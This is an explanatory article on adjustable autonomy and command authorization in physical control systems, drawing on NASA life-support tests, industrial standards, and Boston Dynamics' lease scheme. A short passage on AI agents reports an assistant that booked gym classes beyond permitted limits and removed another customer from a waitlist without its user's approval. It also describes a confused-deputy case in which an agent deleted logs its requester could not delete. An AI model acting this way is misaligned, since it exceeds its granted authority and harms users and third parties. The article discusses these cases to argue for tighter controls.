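# Adjustable autonomy and command authorization: how people take and return control of an autonomous physical system

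## Why a self-running system needs rules for human commands

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change, while a machine runs, which decisions and actions its software takes without a person. Command authorization means giving a person temporary permission to act on a specified part of that machine. Engineers need both when a physical system usually runs itself but must sometimes obey people, as life-support plants, drones, mobile robots and driverless cars do. The controller is the software that runs the physical system by itself. A supervisor is a person who oversees the controller and steps in when necessary. The supervisory system is software between the two that handles requests, locks, notices and changes in autonomy.

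Suppose an engineer stops a pump and disconnects it for repair, but the controller has no record of the repair. The controller switches the pump on when it is next due to run in its cycle. Or a colleague at another workstation, unaware that anyone is near the pump, starts it by command. Neither person was careless, given that the plant keeps no record of who is working on what.

### The water recovery system

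NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston worked on this problem in the early 2000s with a plant that turned wastewater into drinking water for astronauts. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) gives the builders' account. Volunteers supplied urine, shower water and hand-wash water, which four subsystems cleaned in turn. A biological water processor used bacteria to remove organic compounds and ammonia. A reverse-osmosis subsystem then forced the water at high pressure through membranes that held back inorganic material, yielding about 85% cleaned water and 15% brine. An air evaporation subsystem recovered more water from the brine by blowing hot air across a soaked wick and condensing the vapour. A post-processing subsystem polished the water with ion-exchange beds and ultraviolet lamps.

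The controller managed more than 200 sensors and actuators across these subsystems, and the plant ran from January 2001 to April 2002. People still supervised the run, which is usually described as "unattended". For part of January, the manager of the water team wanted a member of staff in the building overnight and at weekends. Fully autonomous operation began in February, and after that a control engineer checked the plant remotely every six hours, including at weekends. Over the test period the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75%, a high figure for experimental hardware. Hardware failures still halted the plant about twenty-five times, and staff had to recalibrate instruments, replace spent wicks and clear tubes that the bacteria had clogged.

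### The three tiers of the controller

The controller, called 3T after its three tiers, came from robotics. The bottom tier has a skill manager for each subsystem, which reads the sensors and drives the pumps and valves. The middle tier is a sequencer that selects and orders procedures to suit the current state of the plant. The top tier is a planner that works out which tasks will meet the goals within the available time and resources, and puts them on the sequencer's agenda. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues illustrate the lower two tiers with acidity control. A skill adjusts the flow of acid or base to hold a set pH, and the sequencer changes the set value when conditions in the wider environment change.

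The sequencer purges the reverse-osmosis subsystem, sending its brine on for evaporation, in five steps. It starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump, turns an outlet valve to relieve pressure downstream, turns the main process valve to its purge position, and turns the outlet valve again to send the flow to a tank. For each valve, the sequencer activates a skill that drives the valve and a monitor that waits until the sensor lines confirm the new position.

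The tiers run in parallel at different speeds. A valve took three or four seconds to turn, and the skill managers broadcast their readings every 15 seconds. The sequencer saved the state of the whole plant every 30 seconds so that staff could restart it quickly, and it ran the reverse-osmosis subsystem through a cycle of about four and a half hours. The top tier was slower still. The engineers did most of its work themselves for the first half of the water test, then added a scheduler that checked the pressure in the bacterial tubes once an hour and chose which tube to clean next.

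The controller owes much of its reliability to how it handles failure. When a skill cannot reach or hold the state it is supposed to maintain, it notifies the sequencer. The sequencer tries alternative procedures and, if none works, puts the equipment in a safe condition. The planner can then make a different plan. This persistence keeps a plant running overnight, but it also prevents a person from simply walking up and intervening. The software can correct a valve position set by an engineer just as it would one caused by a fault, unless its designers have given it a way to tell the two apart.

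NASA's more recent designs divide the work similarly. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype manager for Gateway, a spacecraft that can carry people and also operate on its own. The manager combines a planner, an execution system and a fault-management system.

### Automated, mediated and manual actions

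Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2004), in *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans*, sort actions on the plant by who starts them and who carries them out. An automated action is one the controller takes in normal operation without an outside request. For instance, at set intervals it reverses the flow through the reverse-osmosis membranes to scrape off deposits, an operation called a slough. A mediated action is one the controller carries out because a person asked for it. If water quality drops between scheduled sloughs, an engineer can tell the controller to do an extra one. A manual action is one a person performs directly on the hardware, such as turning a valve.

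The slough appears under two of these headings because it can happen for two different reasons, although the pumps do exactly the same thing in both cases. The automated slough is part of a cycle that the controller already takes into account, while the extra one results from a judgement made outside that cycle and may come at an awkward moment. Manual actions are also hard to track because hand-operated devices seldom have sensors. The software often cannot detect that a person has started or finished a step, so it has to wait for the person to confirm it on a screen.

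According to Martin and colleagues, people resort to manual or mediated actions when the controller has no actuator for the job or when circumstances arise that its normal operation does not cover. Better automation makes both situations less common but does not eliminate them. Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005) look back over a decade of these tests in *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* and still list sensor calibration and filter changes among the jobs that are hard to automate. They add that biological equipment behaves unexpectedly more often than physical and chemical equipment does.

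To do such a job, a person needs authorization, which is permission to act on a stated part of the system, and also needs the system to be in the condition the task requires. A person with both is ready to command, a combination Martin and colleagues call "commanding." An engineer may be authorized to replace worn reverse-osmosis membranes, for example, but she is not ready to command while water is still passing through them at high pressure. That subsystem must first shut down, and the subsystems upstream and downstream of it must be in standby. If the supervisory system only granted permissions, she would have to bring about these conditions herself, working against a controller designed to keep the water moving.

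### Three risks

Martin and colleagues give three reasons for coordinating people with each other and with the controller:

- someone may immediately undo or destroy another's work;
- someone may interfere with the work of others or prevent it;
- the hardware may end up in an unsafe state, as when a pump tries to draw water from a blocked source.

The water test gives a real example of a control system undoing people's work. About halfway through the test, the engineers responsible for the biological processor had to purge its tubes by hand. Purging often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, because the controller's safety logic could not distinguish a deliberate purge from a fault. The shutdown logic worked as designed, and the engineers were right to purge. The controls team had to change the software so that the engineers could purge the tubes without triggering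 a shutdown.

One engineer's command can interfere with a colleague's work because the subsystems depend on each other. The evaporation subsystem has a pump that sends its condensed water onward, and the controller ran that pump whenever reverse osmosis was not supplying the final stage, for example during a purge. The test engineers could use screen commands to operate individual pumps and valves or to run whole procedures, such as the purge. If an engineer had opened up the condensate pump in the middle of a cycle, a colleague who ordered a purge of a different subsystem could have started the pump without even thinking about it.

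The test showed that unsafe combinations of pump settings can damage equipment, although software failures caused the damage, not people. Faulty network data twice crashed the skill managers, leaving the pumps at their last settings. In one case, the condensate pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the ion-exchange beds, which staff had to repack by hand. In the other, the reverse-osmosis subsystem drained the vessel that fed it and drew air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them. To prevent this, the team added a timer to each skill manager that put its subsystem into a protected state after five minutes without contact from the sequencer. The bacteria could survive only five or six hours without circulating water, and the first time a controller fault stopped the flow overnight, the team needed two weeks to establish new colonies.

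The evidence for the three risks is uneven. Undone work and ruined hardware both occurred in the plant, but Martin and colleagues infer the risk of clashes between two people from the system's design and give no count of incidents. Their argument is still strong, because a clash requires only two people with access to the same pumps and no shared record of what each is doing.

### Where adjustable autonomy came from

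Designers had usually set a system's level of autonomy before it began operating, and many systems offered only automatic or manual operation. In the late 1990s, NASA researchers planning crewed missions to Mars found this too limited. Dorais and colleagues defined adjustable autonomy as a system's ability to move among many levels of autonomy during operation, whether a user, another system or the system itself makes the change.

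They also pointed out that "level of autonomy" can mean several things: how complex a command the system can execute, how many of its subsystems run automatically, when it will override manual control, and how long it can operate alone. By the first measure, a rover that can find layered rock on command is more autonomous than one that can only drive ten metres forward, but it might need help every afternoon while the simpler rover could run alone for a year. A single scale from "manual" to "automatic" cannot show these differences. The engineer at the pump mainly needs to know which subsystems remain automatic and when the controller may override her commands.

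A shortage of people and time motivated adjustable autonomy. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, so ground staff cannot run a Mars base minute by minute. One mission timetable from the period gave each astronaut a total of one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. By comparison, dozens of people then watched the systems of a single space shuttle flight around the clock. Dorais and colleagues aimed to make human involvement as capable as possible and as seldom necessary as possible. Full automation would have met only the second aim. They thought it simpler to build a controller that could call on a person for help than one that had to handle every situation alone.

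In an early large trial in 1997, four people lived in a sealed chamber at Johnson for 91 days. Wheat growing in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and physical and chemical equipment served the other three. Every few days an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste, using oxygen and producing more carbon dioxide for the wheat. For 73 days, a 3T controller moved the gases among the crew chamber, the plant chamber, an airlock and several tanks. Its planner scheduled the incinerations along with planting and harvesting.

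Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that people had staffed the control console in earlier tests for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The new controller typically needed six to eight hours of engineers' console time a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With an incineration every four days and a harvest roughly every three weeks, that comes to about 17 to 20 hours a week, with the extra jobs taking more time than routine supervision.

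The comparison is between one test and earlier tests that ran different equipment, so it is not a controlled measurement. It also covers only one console. People still staffed the wider test day and night, because other life-support equipment had no such automation. Even with generous allowance for both limits, the saving is large. The engineer, who had been watching readings and adjusting settings, now spent the remaining hours mostly on other work and stepped in for exceptions. *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 1998) calls this management by exception.

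Manual intervention was common enough to shape the design. Schreckenghost, in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, groups the reasons for it in 1997 into novel or uncontrollable events, missing instruments, safety, and the user's preference for another tactic. Safety was the clearest reason, because the controller had to be kept from injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside. The builders therefore let a person take over the work of any tier. For example, an engineer could take over oxygen control, reroute the gas by hand, and then return the job to the software. While she had control, the software kept monitoring but did not overwrite her commands.

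The new role had drawbacks that Schreckenghost and colleagues recognised at the time. A person who steps in only occasionally knows less about the plant's current state and, without regular practice, may lose the skill to deal with a fault. She is also less likely to know what her colleagues are doing. In 1997 the rules confined all monitoring and control to one control room. By the time of the water test, the engineers were watching the plant from their offices and used telephone and email to tell each other about manual work.

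### The supervisory system

No software granted authorizations during the sixteen-month water run. For security reasons, the engineers could not command the plant from outside the laboratory, although several times they would have liked to restart a subsystem from a desk or from home. Bonasso and colleagues listed what remote commanding would require, including proof that a user is entitled to give commands, a way to handle conflicting commands from two authorized users, and prompt feedback on results. A follow-on project at Johnson, Distributed Collaboration and Interaction, took up those requirements.

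In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe the personal liaison agent that each user of that system has, a program called Ariel (Attentive Remote Interaction and Execution Liaison). Ariel filters notices according to the user's role, tracks the user's tasks and location, and passes requests for control to a single authorization manager. The manager keeps the only record of who holds authorization for which part of the plant, and it normally refuses a request that overlaps with one already granted. A third program predicts what an activity will affect. It uses the controller's models of the plant and its procedures, reads the current state of eight valves and ten pumps, and lists any conflicts with the state the activity needs. When the manager approves a request, this third program triggers the controller to reconfigure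 the plant.

Martin and colleagues deliberately kept these programs outside the controller, because its work is time-critical and extra processing for human users could slow it down. The separation also suited the way such projects develop, since a team has to show that the automation works before anyone will pay for better ways to interrupt it. The drawback is that the supervisory software can take account only of what is in its models. In 2004 these covered just four activities: the extra membrane slough, the replacement of membranes, the manual clearing of the bacterial tubes, and the calibration of pressure sensors. The software also could not physically stop anyone in the laboratory from cutting the power to a pump, so it depended largely on people's willingness to cooperate.

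A cooperating engineer follows a fixed sequence when working on the plant. She requests control for a named activity. The supervisory system checks the request, locks the relevant part of the plant, and reconfigures the hardware and the controller. She does the work, then releases the lock.

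## Deciding who may ask for control

When an engineer asks for control, the supervisory system has to check who she is, whether she may command this equipment at all, and whether someone else is controlling it now. It can authenticate her with a password or a cryptographic key, for instance. Her credentials, such as a role or a qualification, show whether she is entitled to ask for control. Because control can change hands from one minute to the next, the system needs a live record to tell whether a colleague already has it.

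A person can pass one of these checks and fail another. A visiting electrician may have a valid login but no valid reason to be near the reverse-osmosis membranes. The engineer who knows the membranes best still has to wait if a colleague has taken them apart. If a plant relies on one shared password, its control system can't distinguish these cases, because everyone who knows the password appears as the same user with the same rights.

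Security standards often use "authorization" to mean the standing permissions that come with a role. That is broader than the temporary licence that NASA's authorization manager granted for a particular job.

### What NASA's authorization manager took for granted

The manager at Johnson Space Center kept only the live record. Martin and colleagues built it on the assumption that everyone who asked for control already had the necessary authentication, skills and certificates. Users logged in to the supervisory software, so each request came with a name, but the manager did not check that person's qualifications. Users could also bypass the software, although passwords gave some protection to actions taken through it.

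Martin and colleagues wanted to add credential checks later. They thought the plant could operate without them because they expected every user to be a highly trained member of a NASA crew, and because they meant the process to coordinate users rather than to keep people out. Users also had reason to use the manager, since it warned them of conflicts and the software then prepared the plant for their work.

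This reasoning is sound for a laboratory where a few trained colleagues share a goal, but it is much weaker once contractors are involved. A contractor may be an excellent pump mechanic and still not know how soon this plant's bacteria die after the water stops.

Open networks undermine the argument from coordination, because an outsider who reaches the controls may want to cause a conflict and would not be deterred by a warning about one. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, lists several incidents. Tornado sirens sounded across Dallas when there was no tornado. Attackers sent unauthorized commands to substation breakers in Ukraine in 2015 and to pumping stations in the Maroochy water breach. In 2026, a campaign against water systems sent unauthorized commands to several victims' controllers.

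A designer cannot take a software agent's training for granted, and the agent may ask for control on behalf of someone who has no right to it.

### What the decision depends on

An engineer's identity matters mainly because it can be used to look up her role and qualifications. Her role covers a class of jobs, such as operating or maintaining the plant. A qualification is narrower and can lapse. For example, a maintenance engineer's training on high-pressure membranes may be out of date.

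The location of the person asking for control matters because someone standing at a pump can see whether a colleague is working on it, but someone at home cannot. The type of command also matters, since reading a pressure sensor is harmless, while an extra membrane slough interrupts production and a membrane replacement requires taking a whole subsystem apart.

Finally, a command that is safe at one moment can do damage at another. The extra slough, for example, requires the reverse-osmosis subsystem to shut down first. MITRE's definition of an unauthorized command also includes commands sent without the conditions they need to work as intended.

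An operator's qualification may last for years and their role for months, but the state of the plant can change within seconds. If the system checks all three only once, at login, it will sometimes decide who may ask for control based on outdated facts.

To detect unauthorized commands, MITRE recommends an alert when no authorized operator or engineer accounts for a command to a given target and the command also either falls outside an approved maintenance window or has no matching change record. The check therefore uses records of planned work, which most plants already keep, as well as the sender's identity.

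### Identity and roles in industrial standards

IEC 62443-3-3 is the broadest of the relevant standards and covers the security of industrial control systems in general. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition in 2013. IEC (2013) derives detailed requirements from seven foundational ones, including "identification and authentication" and "use control". Open Security Architecture's *IEC 62443-3-3* lists separate requirements for identifying human users and for identifying software processes and devices. Use control means enforcing each identified user's permissions, with provisions for special cases such as a supervisor's override or dual approval.

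IEC 62443-3-3 does not specify roles for particular industries. IEC 62351-8 does this for electric power, using role-based access control. An organization assigns permissions to roles and roles to people, so it doesn't have to maintain a separate list of rights for each employee. The second edition (IEC, 2026) defines mandatory roles, a format in which organizations can exchange their own roles, and the access tokens that carry a role to the equipment. The guiding principle is least privilege, meaning that nobody should have more permissions than a task requires. The alternative is what IEC calls an all-or-nothing "super-user", who can see all data and issue every command.

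The standard applies to people, automated systems and software applications, and calls them all "subjects". A subject can be a person at a panel, a person connecting from elsewhere, or a program at another substation. The standard would therefore cover an AI agent as written.

The 2026 edition replaced the 2020 edition (IEC, 2020), which IEC withdrew on 22 July 2026. The main change is that separate documents, rather than the standard itself, now map roles to permissions on specific pieces of equipment data, so that the same roles can work with data models other than IEC 61850. The new edition also lets equipment fetch role information from a central directory and defines security events, from routine notices to alarms that require immediate action.

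A utility that adopts the 2026 edition therefore needs a second document to find out what a given role may do to a given breaker. It also has to decide who gets which role, because IEC leaves that outside the standard. Qualifications matter in that decision. If a manager gives the operator role to someone whose training has lapsed, the access token will still be valid and the equipment will accept it.

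### Where a command comes from

If permission depended only on role, a qualified operator in a distant control centre could close a circuit breaker while a technician is testing it. IEC 61850, the standard for communication in electrical substations, addresses this with "control authority", which determines where a device accepts commands from. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, explain the scheme from the standard's 2020 editions and test it on a relay, the electronic device that opens and closes a breaker on command.

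The scheme has four levels. At the process level, a person operates the breaker by hand in the substation yard. The bay level covers the relay and local controller for one part of the substation, the station level covers the substation's control room, and the remote level covers control centres that may be in another city.

Each command sent over the network carries a number for its origin. Commands from operators at the bay, station and remote levels carry 1, 2 and 3, and automatic commands from those levels carry 4, 5 and 6. The number 7 stands for a maintenance tool and 8 for an unidentified sender.

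Four settings determine which commands get through. The breaker has its own local setting, usually controlled by a physical key in the yard. The bay has a local setting (called Loc), the station has a setting that claims authority for the control room (LocSta), and a multiple-level setting (MltLev) allows more than one level to command at a time. The relay applies the highest row of this table that matches its settings:

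| Setting that is on | Levels accepted, multiple-level off | Levels accepted, multiple-level on |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker local | None | None |
| Bay local | Bay | Bay |
| Station authority | Station | Bay and station |
| None of these | Remote | Bay, station and remote |

Suppose a technician has set the bay to local, and an operator in the control centre orders the breaker to close. The command carries the number 3, which belongs to the remote level. The breaker's own local setting is off, so the relay can still accept some commands from the network. But because the bay is set to local, the relay accepts only commands from the bay, whatever the multiple-level setting. The relay therefore rejects the command, and the breaker stays open.

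Corna and Oliveira tested this case. The relay refused all four commands from the station and remote levels with the reason "blocked by switching hierarchy". It refused a command from an unidentified sender with "no access authority" and a command with the nonexistent number 9 with "not supported". These reasons are useful because the operator learns that someone has taken local control and can telephone the substation instead of trying again. Corna and Oliveira point out that older protocols such as Modbus and DNP3 do not identify the source of a command. They also conclude that the relay accepted the maintenance tool, but their results include no command with the number 7.

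If all the settings are off when the technician switches the bay back, the relay accepts commands only from the remote level and rejects them even from an operator in the substation's own control room.

The test also shows a hazard for the technician. Setting the bay to local blocked commands from distant people and programs, but the relay still carried out the number 4 command, which came from the bay's automatic controller. NASA's controller posed a similar hazard because it could restart a pump during a repair. When Corna and Oliveira turned the key at the breaker itself, the relay rejected every command numbered 1 to 6.

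Relays from different manufacturers may treat the local/remote switch differently. In *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 2/8*, part of a discussion among users of the standard, Rodriguez del Castillo (2021) asked whether the local/remote setting should apply to automatic commands at all, and noted that the answer depended on the implementation at the time. Tom Berry, another participant, proposed that automatic commands should normally follow the same rules as an operator's, with an optional setting for customers who want something else. At least one manufacturer's relays accept automatic commands in every position of the switch, including "off". UCAIug's *Issues #5961* also records a complaint that a conformance test did not specify the station and multiple-level settings, so its expected result could be wrong. A utility should therefore test its own relays before a technician relies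 on the switch.

Control authority also does not identify who sent a command. According to the *REX640 Technical Manual*, for a relay made by ABB, the sender's own software always sets the origin number, and the relay does not check it in its default mode. The number is therefore the sender's own claim, only as reliable as the authentication behind it. IEC 61850 shows where authority lies among honest participants, so it is more like NASA's coordination manager than a security mechanism for keeping intruders out.

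### When the requester is an AI agent

Substations already use automatic commands, but a load-shedding program follows rules an engineer can read in advance. An agent built on a large language model interprets instructions and chooses its own steps, and the text it reads while working can change what it does. A role can limit which commands the agent may issue, but it gives much less assurance about which of those commands it will choose.

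In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can invent plausible but false information and partly because problems can grow before the operator notices them.

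The guidance allows AI to adjust control logic in some cases, provided that safety thresholds, independent sensors or changes in the plant's state bring a person in. For AI that only analyses data, CISA prefers that the plant send data out and that the AI have no standing connection back in. An AI system that can only advise never requests control, so the plant avoids the difficult question of its permissions. CISA also wants logs to record an AI system under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines. The origin numbers in IEC 61850 are not enough for this, because the number 6 would cover both an AI agent in a control centre and a simple restoration routine, so a plant would have to record the agent's identity separately.

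Later guidance is stricter about agents, though like the earlier guidance it is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with CISA and four other agencies and published in May 2026, recommends that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most commands to a water plant or a substation. It also notes that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so current use goes well beyond what it recommends.

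For organizations that use agents anyway, the Directorate recommends these controls:

- each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and the system refuses any agent missing from a trusted register;
- a central service checks the agent's permission at every request, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date;
- powerful actions require credentials issued for the occasion;
- high-impact actions require a person's approval, and the system's designers or operators decide which actions those are;
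- agents cannot change their own privileges or pass them on without a time limit and a record.

The most serious permission problem is the "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own rights to do something its requester is not allowed to do. In one of the Directorate's examples, an organization gives a software-update agent broad access to its computers. A user outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, even though the user does not.

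The Directorate gives no formula for how an agent's permissions should relate to a person's, but its recommendations point to a simple one. Let U be the commands the user may give, A the commands the agent may give for anyone, and T the commands the present task requires. The plant should accept from the agent only commands that belong to all three sets:

U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose a technician at the water plant may order an extra slough but not a purge, and an agent may order either on behalf of suitable users. If the technician asks the agent to improve water quality, the plant should accept a slough from the agent but refuse a purge. If an engineer who may order both asks the agent only for a report, the plant should refuse both, since a report needs neither. The engineer may also replace membranes, but the agent may not do so on the engineer's behalf, because its own permissions cover only sloughs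 and purges.

The plant has to apply this rule itself. A low-stakes case from August 2026 suggests why. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes press reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. An ordinary customer presumably isn't allowed to do either, so a booking system that enforced the user's own limits would have refused both.

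The rule does not help when the user has the right to give a command but never meant the agent to give it. An engineer who is allowed to order a purge might ask an agent to bring a reading down, then find that it purged the subsystem to do so. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that users usually state the result they want much more clearly than the authority they are giving away, and may expect to keep the consequential decisions for themselves.

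Human approval is a limited remedy. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests burden the user, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it. For physical plants, the agencies' cautious position seems right at present. An agent can prepare a command and explain its reasons, and a qualified person can then issue it under their own name.

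### When checks slow an emergency

Every authorization check takes time and can fail. An operator watching the pressure rise may find that her password has expired or that the directory storing her role is unreachable. Martin and colleagues were particularly concerned that an enforced refusal could stop someone from taking necessary action on a life-support system. NASA's software was easy to bypass, which weakened security but would also let someone act in an emergency.

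IEC 62443-3-3 addresses this with a constraint called "support of essential functions", which applies to all its other requirements. Essential functions protect people, the environment and the equipment, and keep the plant available. Access control must not block them. For example, several wrong passwords might reasonably lock an office account, but they must not lock an account that an operator needs for an essential function. A European draft amendment to the companion standard for components, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would change that standard's clause on support of essential functions.

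Under IEC 61850, no control authority setting blocks a person from operating the breaker by hand in the yard. The substation therefore depends on its fence and locked gate to keep unauthorized people away from the breaker.

Another compromise is to let many people stop a machine but only a few start it, as with emergency-stop buttons. This works well for a pump that has caught someone's sleeve, but less well for NASA's biological processor, where an unnecessary stop could kill the bacteria.

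Refusing a command is not always safe. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. This suits office software, but a water plant has to keep water moving while it waits for that person, so CISA recommends that AI-enabled processes fall back to conventional automation or manual control. The system can then refuse the agent's command without interrupting the process.

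The exemption for essential functions works only if the owner decides beforehand which functions are essential. If the list is too short, an operator may be unable to act in an emergency, and if it is too long, an intruder can simply choose a command on it.

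## Locking out other commanders while one acts

An engineer who takes the reverse-osmosis membranes apart needs sole control of that part of the plant until she has finished. With a lock-out, the supervisory system lets no one else control that part while she holds authorization over it. An authorization's scope is the part of the plant it covers. Designers have to decide how large a scope to lock and what happens to the lock if its holder stops responding.

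### NASA's exclusive rule

The authorization manager at Johnson Space Center used a tree of parts, with the whole water recovery system (WRS) at the top and its four subsystems below it: the biological water processor (BWP), reverse osmosis (RO), the air evaporation system (AES) and the post-processing system (PPS).

WRS = {BWP, RO, AES, PPS}

Under Martin and colleagues' rule, when an agent (a person or a program) asks for component x, the manager grants the request if and only if no other agent holds x, any part of x, or anything that contains x.

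For the symbols, let Auth(a, x) mean that agent a holds authorization over x, and let Sub(x, y) mean that x is part of y. The manager grants Auth(b, x) if all of these are true:

- ∀a: ¬Auth(a, x), so nobody holds x itself;
- ∀a, ∀y: Sub(y, x) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y), so nobody holds a part of x;
- ∀a, ∀y: Sub(x, y) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y), so nobody holds anything that contains x.

Suppose Ann holds RO and nobody holds anything else. Ben wants to clear the tubes of the biological processor by hand, which requires BWP. Carla wants to run an extra slough of the membranes, which requires RO. Dev wants to replace the membranes, which the manager treats as a job on the whole WRS because it also affects the neighbouring subsystems.

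| Request | Component itself | Its parts | What contains it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for BWP | Free | None in the tree | WRS is free | Grant |
| Carla asks for RO | Ann holds it | None in the tree | WRS is free | Refuse |
| Dev asks for WRS | Free | Ann holds RO | Nothing | Refuse |

Once Ben has BWP, Dev has to wait for both Ann and Ben. If Dev had asked first, the manager would have refused all the others, along with anyone who wanted to work only on the post-processing subsystem.

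In the words, only another agent's hold blocks a request, but in the symbols any agent's hold does, including that of the agent asking. Suppose Ann is working on RO and finds that the fault extends into the evaporation subsystem. Under the words, she can widen her authorization to WRS as long as no colleague holds anything, but under the symbols her own hold on RO blocks her. She would have to release it first, and a colleague could take it before she asked again. Martin and colleagues recognised that a fault can change the scope of a job but left that case to future work.

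### Why two grants cannot overlap

Any two components in a tree are either identical, nested one inside the other, or separate, so the three conditions cover every way a new request could overlap an existing authorization.

At the start nobody holds an authorization, so no scopes overlap. A new grant can't create an overlap, because the manager first checks for every possible kind. A release only removes an authorization, so it can't create an overlap either. Therefore no sequence of grants and releases can leave two people with overlapping scopes.

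This argument depends on two details of the implementation. One is that Sub must include indirect parts. If the engineers extended the tree to individual pumps, a pump inside RO would also have to count as part of WRS. Otherwise, Dev could get control of the whole plant while Ann had one of its pumps taken apart.

The manager also has to check the record and write the grant as a single step. Suppose Ann's and Ben's workstations each kept their own copy of the record, and both engineers asked for RO in the same half second. Both copies would show RO as free, and both workstations would grant it. A single shared record could fail the same way if the manager checked Ben's request after checking Ann's but before writing her grant. NASA's manager therefore kept one central record and synchronised access to it. It also granted authorization before the plant began to reconfigure, because the valve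 movements that prepare the plant for one job can disturb another.

The proof covers only the agents that use the record. Martin and colleagues defined the controller as a possible holder, but in 2004 it did not yet request authorizations. They planned to add this so that people would not unknowingly act on the plant during a critical automatic operation. Until then, Ann could still interrupt the controller's work, although the lock kept Ben from interfering with hers.

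### How much of the plant to lock

Locking a whole subsystem refuses some work that would have been harmless. Ann might be replacing an ultraviolet lamp in the post-processing subsystem while Ben wants to calibrate a sensor at the other end of it. Martin and colleagues proposed a weaker condition that they believed would allow as much simultaneous work as possible without risking a conflict. Two activities may run together if:

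- the configurations they require do not conflict;
- no action taken for one affects the same component or state value as any action taken for the other.

The actions include preparing the plant as well as doing the job itself. State values matter because two engineers turning different valves can both change the pressure in the same tube.

In symbols, let C(A) be the configuration that activity A requires, and let E(A) be the set of components and state values that its actions affect. Activities A and B may run together if C(A) and C(B) are compatible and

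E(A) ∩ E(B) = ∅

Read literally, the condition has a gap. Suppose Ben's repair requires a valve to be closed, and it already is, so nobody has to touch it. Ann's job doesn't require the valve to start in any particular position, but midway through the job she opens it to flush a line. The two starting configurations are compatible, and only Ann's actions affect the valve, so the condition allows both jobs at once. When she opens the valve, water flows into Ben's repair. The condition must also require that neither person's actions disturb a state the other relies on.

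The condition also prevents Ann and Ben from working at the same time even if both need the same pump switched off, because their actions affect the same component. This caution is reasonable if the system restores the plant after each job, because the pump would start while Ben was still working if Ann finished first. A better system would keep the pump off until both had finished.

NASA's team could not use the weaker condition because they lacked the models for it. The manager relied on the controller's models, which did not cover required pressures or the controller's own operating settings. They also left out purely manual procedures, since the controller never carried them out. The team wrote new models of how to prepare the plant for each activity, but then found that two activities could still clash even when their preparations were compatible.

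They therefore chose coarse locks. If an activity affected any component of a subsystem, the manager locked the whole subsystem. If it affected several subsystems, or the flow of water between them, the manager locked the whole plant.

By that rule, membrane replacement and calibration of the biological processor's pressure sensors, two of the four activities the software supported, would lock out everyone else. Calibration would do so because it disconnects the processor from the subsystems downstream. It was due only about every three months, and Martin and colleagues found no disadvantage in coarse locking for the few activities and scenarios they considered. This is weak evidence that coarse locking would suit a larger plant with several maintenance crews, where people would have to wait to do work that could safely overlap. A trivial job could also delay an urgent one, so such systems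 need a way to override a lock.

Coarse locks can also be too small. For manual jobs, the manager determined the lock's scope from the preparation alone, because it had no model of the job itself. If an engineer's manual work extended to a subsystem that the preparation had not involved, the lock would not cover that subsystem.

### A lease for a robot

An authorization from NASA's manager lasted until its holder released it. If Ann forgot to release RO and went home, she would still be listed as its holder in the morning. Boston Dynamics avoids this problem on Spot, its four-legged robot, by using leases, which are authorizations that expire unless the holder keeps renewing them.

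Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how a program gets and keeps control of the robot:

1. The program acquires the lease, which it can do if nobody owns it.
2. It renews the lease by regularly sending a message to show that it is still in contact.
3. It attaches the lease to every command that controls the robot. Programs can read camera images or the robot's state without one.
4. It returns the lease when it has finished, so that the next program doesn't have to wait for it to lapse.

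If the renewals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it. If the owner resumes contact before another program does so, the lease becomes "fresh" again.

Boston Dynamics' *Lease*, the reference page for its programming library, gives a default interval of two seconds between a program's renewals of its lease. How long the robot waits before treating the lease as stale is a separate interval. If the renewals stop, the robot treats this as a loss of communication. It typically stops and powers off, and the holder loses the lease. Shutting down suits a walking robot better than it would suit NASA's plant, where the bacteria need moving water. A lease on the plant's biological processor would have to end with the controller taking over again.

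A renewal shows that a program is running, but not that anyone is paying attention. Spot's library sends renewals from a background process, which could continue after the operator's screen freezes. Boston Dynamics therefore lets developers add a check that stops the renewals if the interface hangs. Even with that check, the robot cannot detect whether the operator has left the room.

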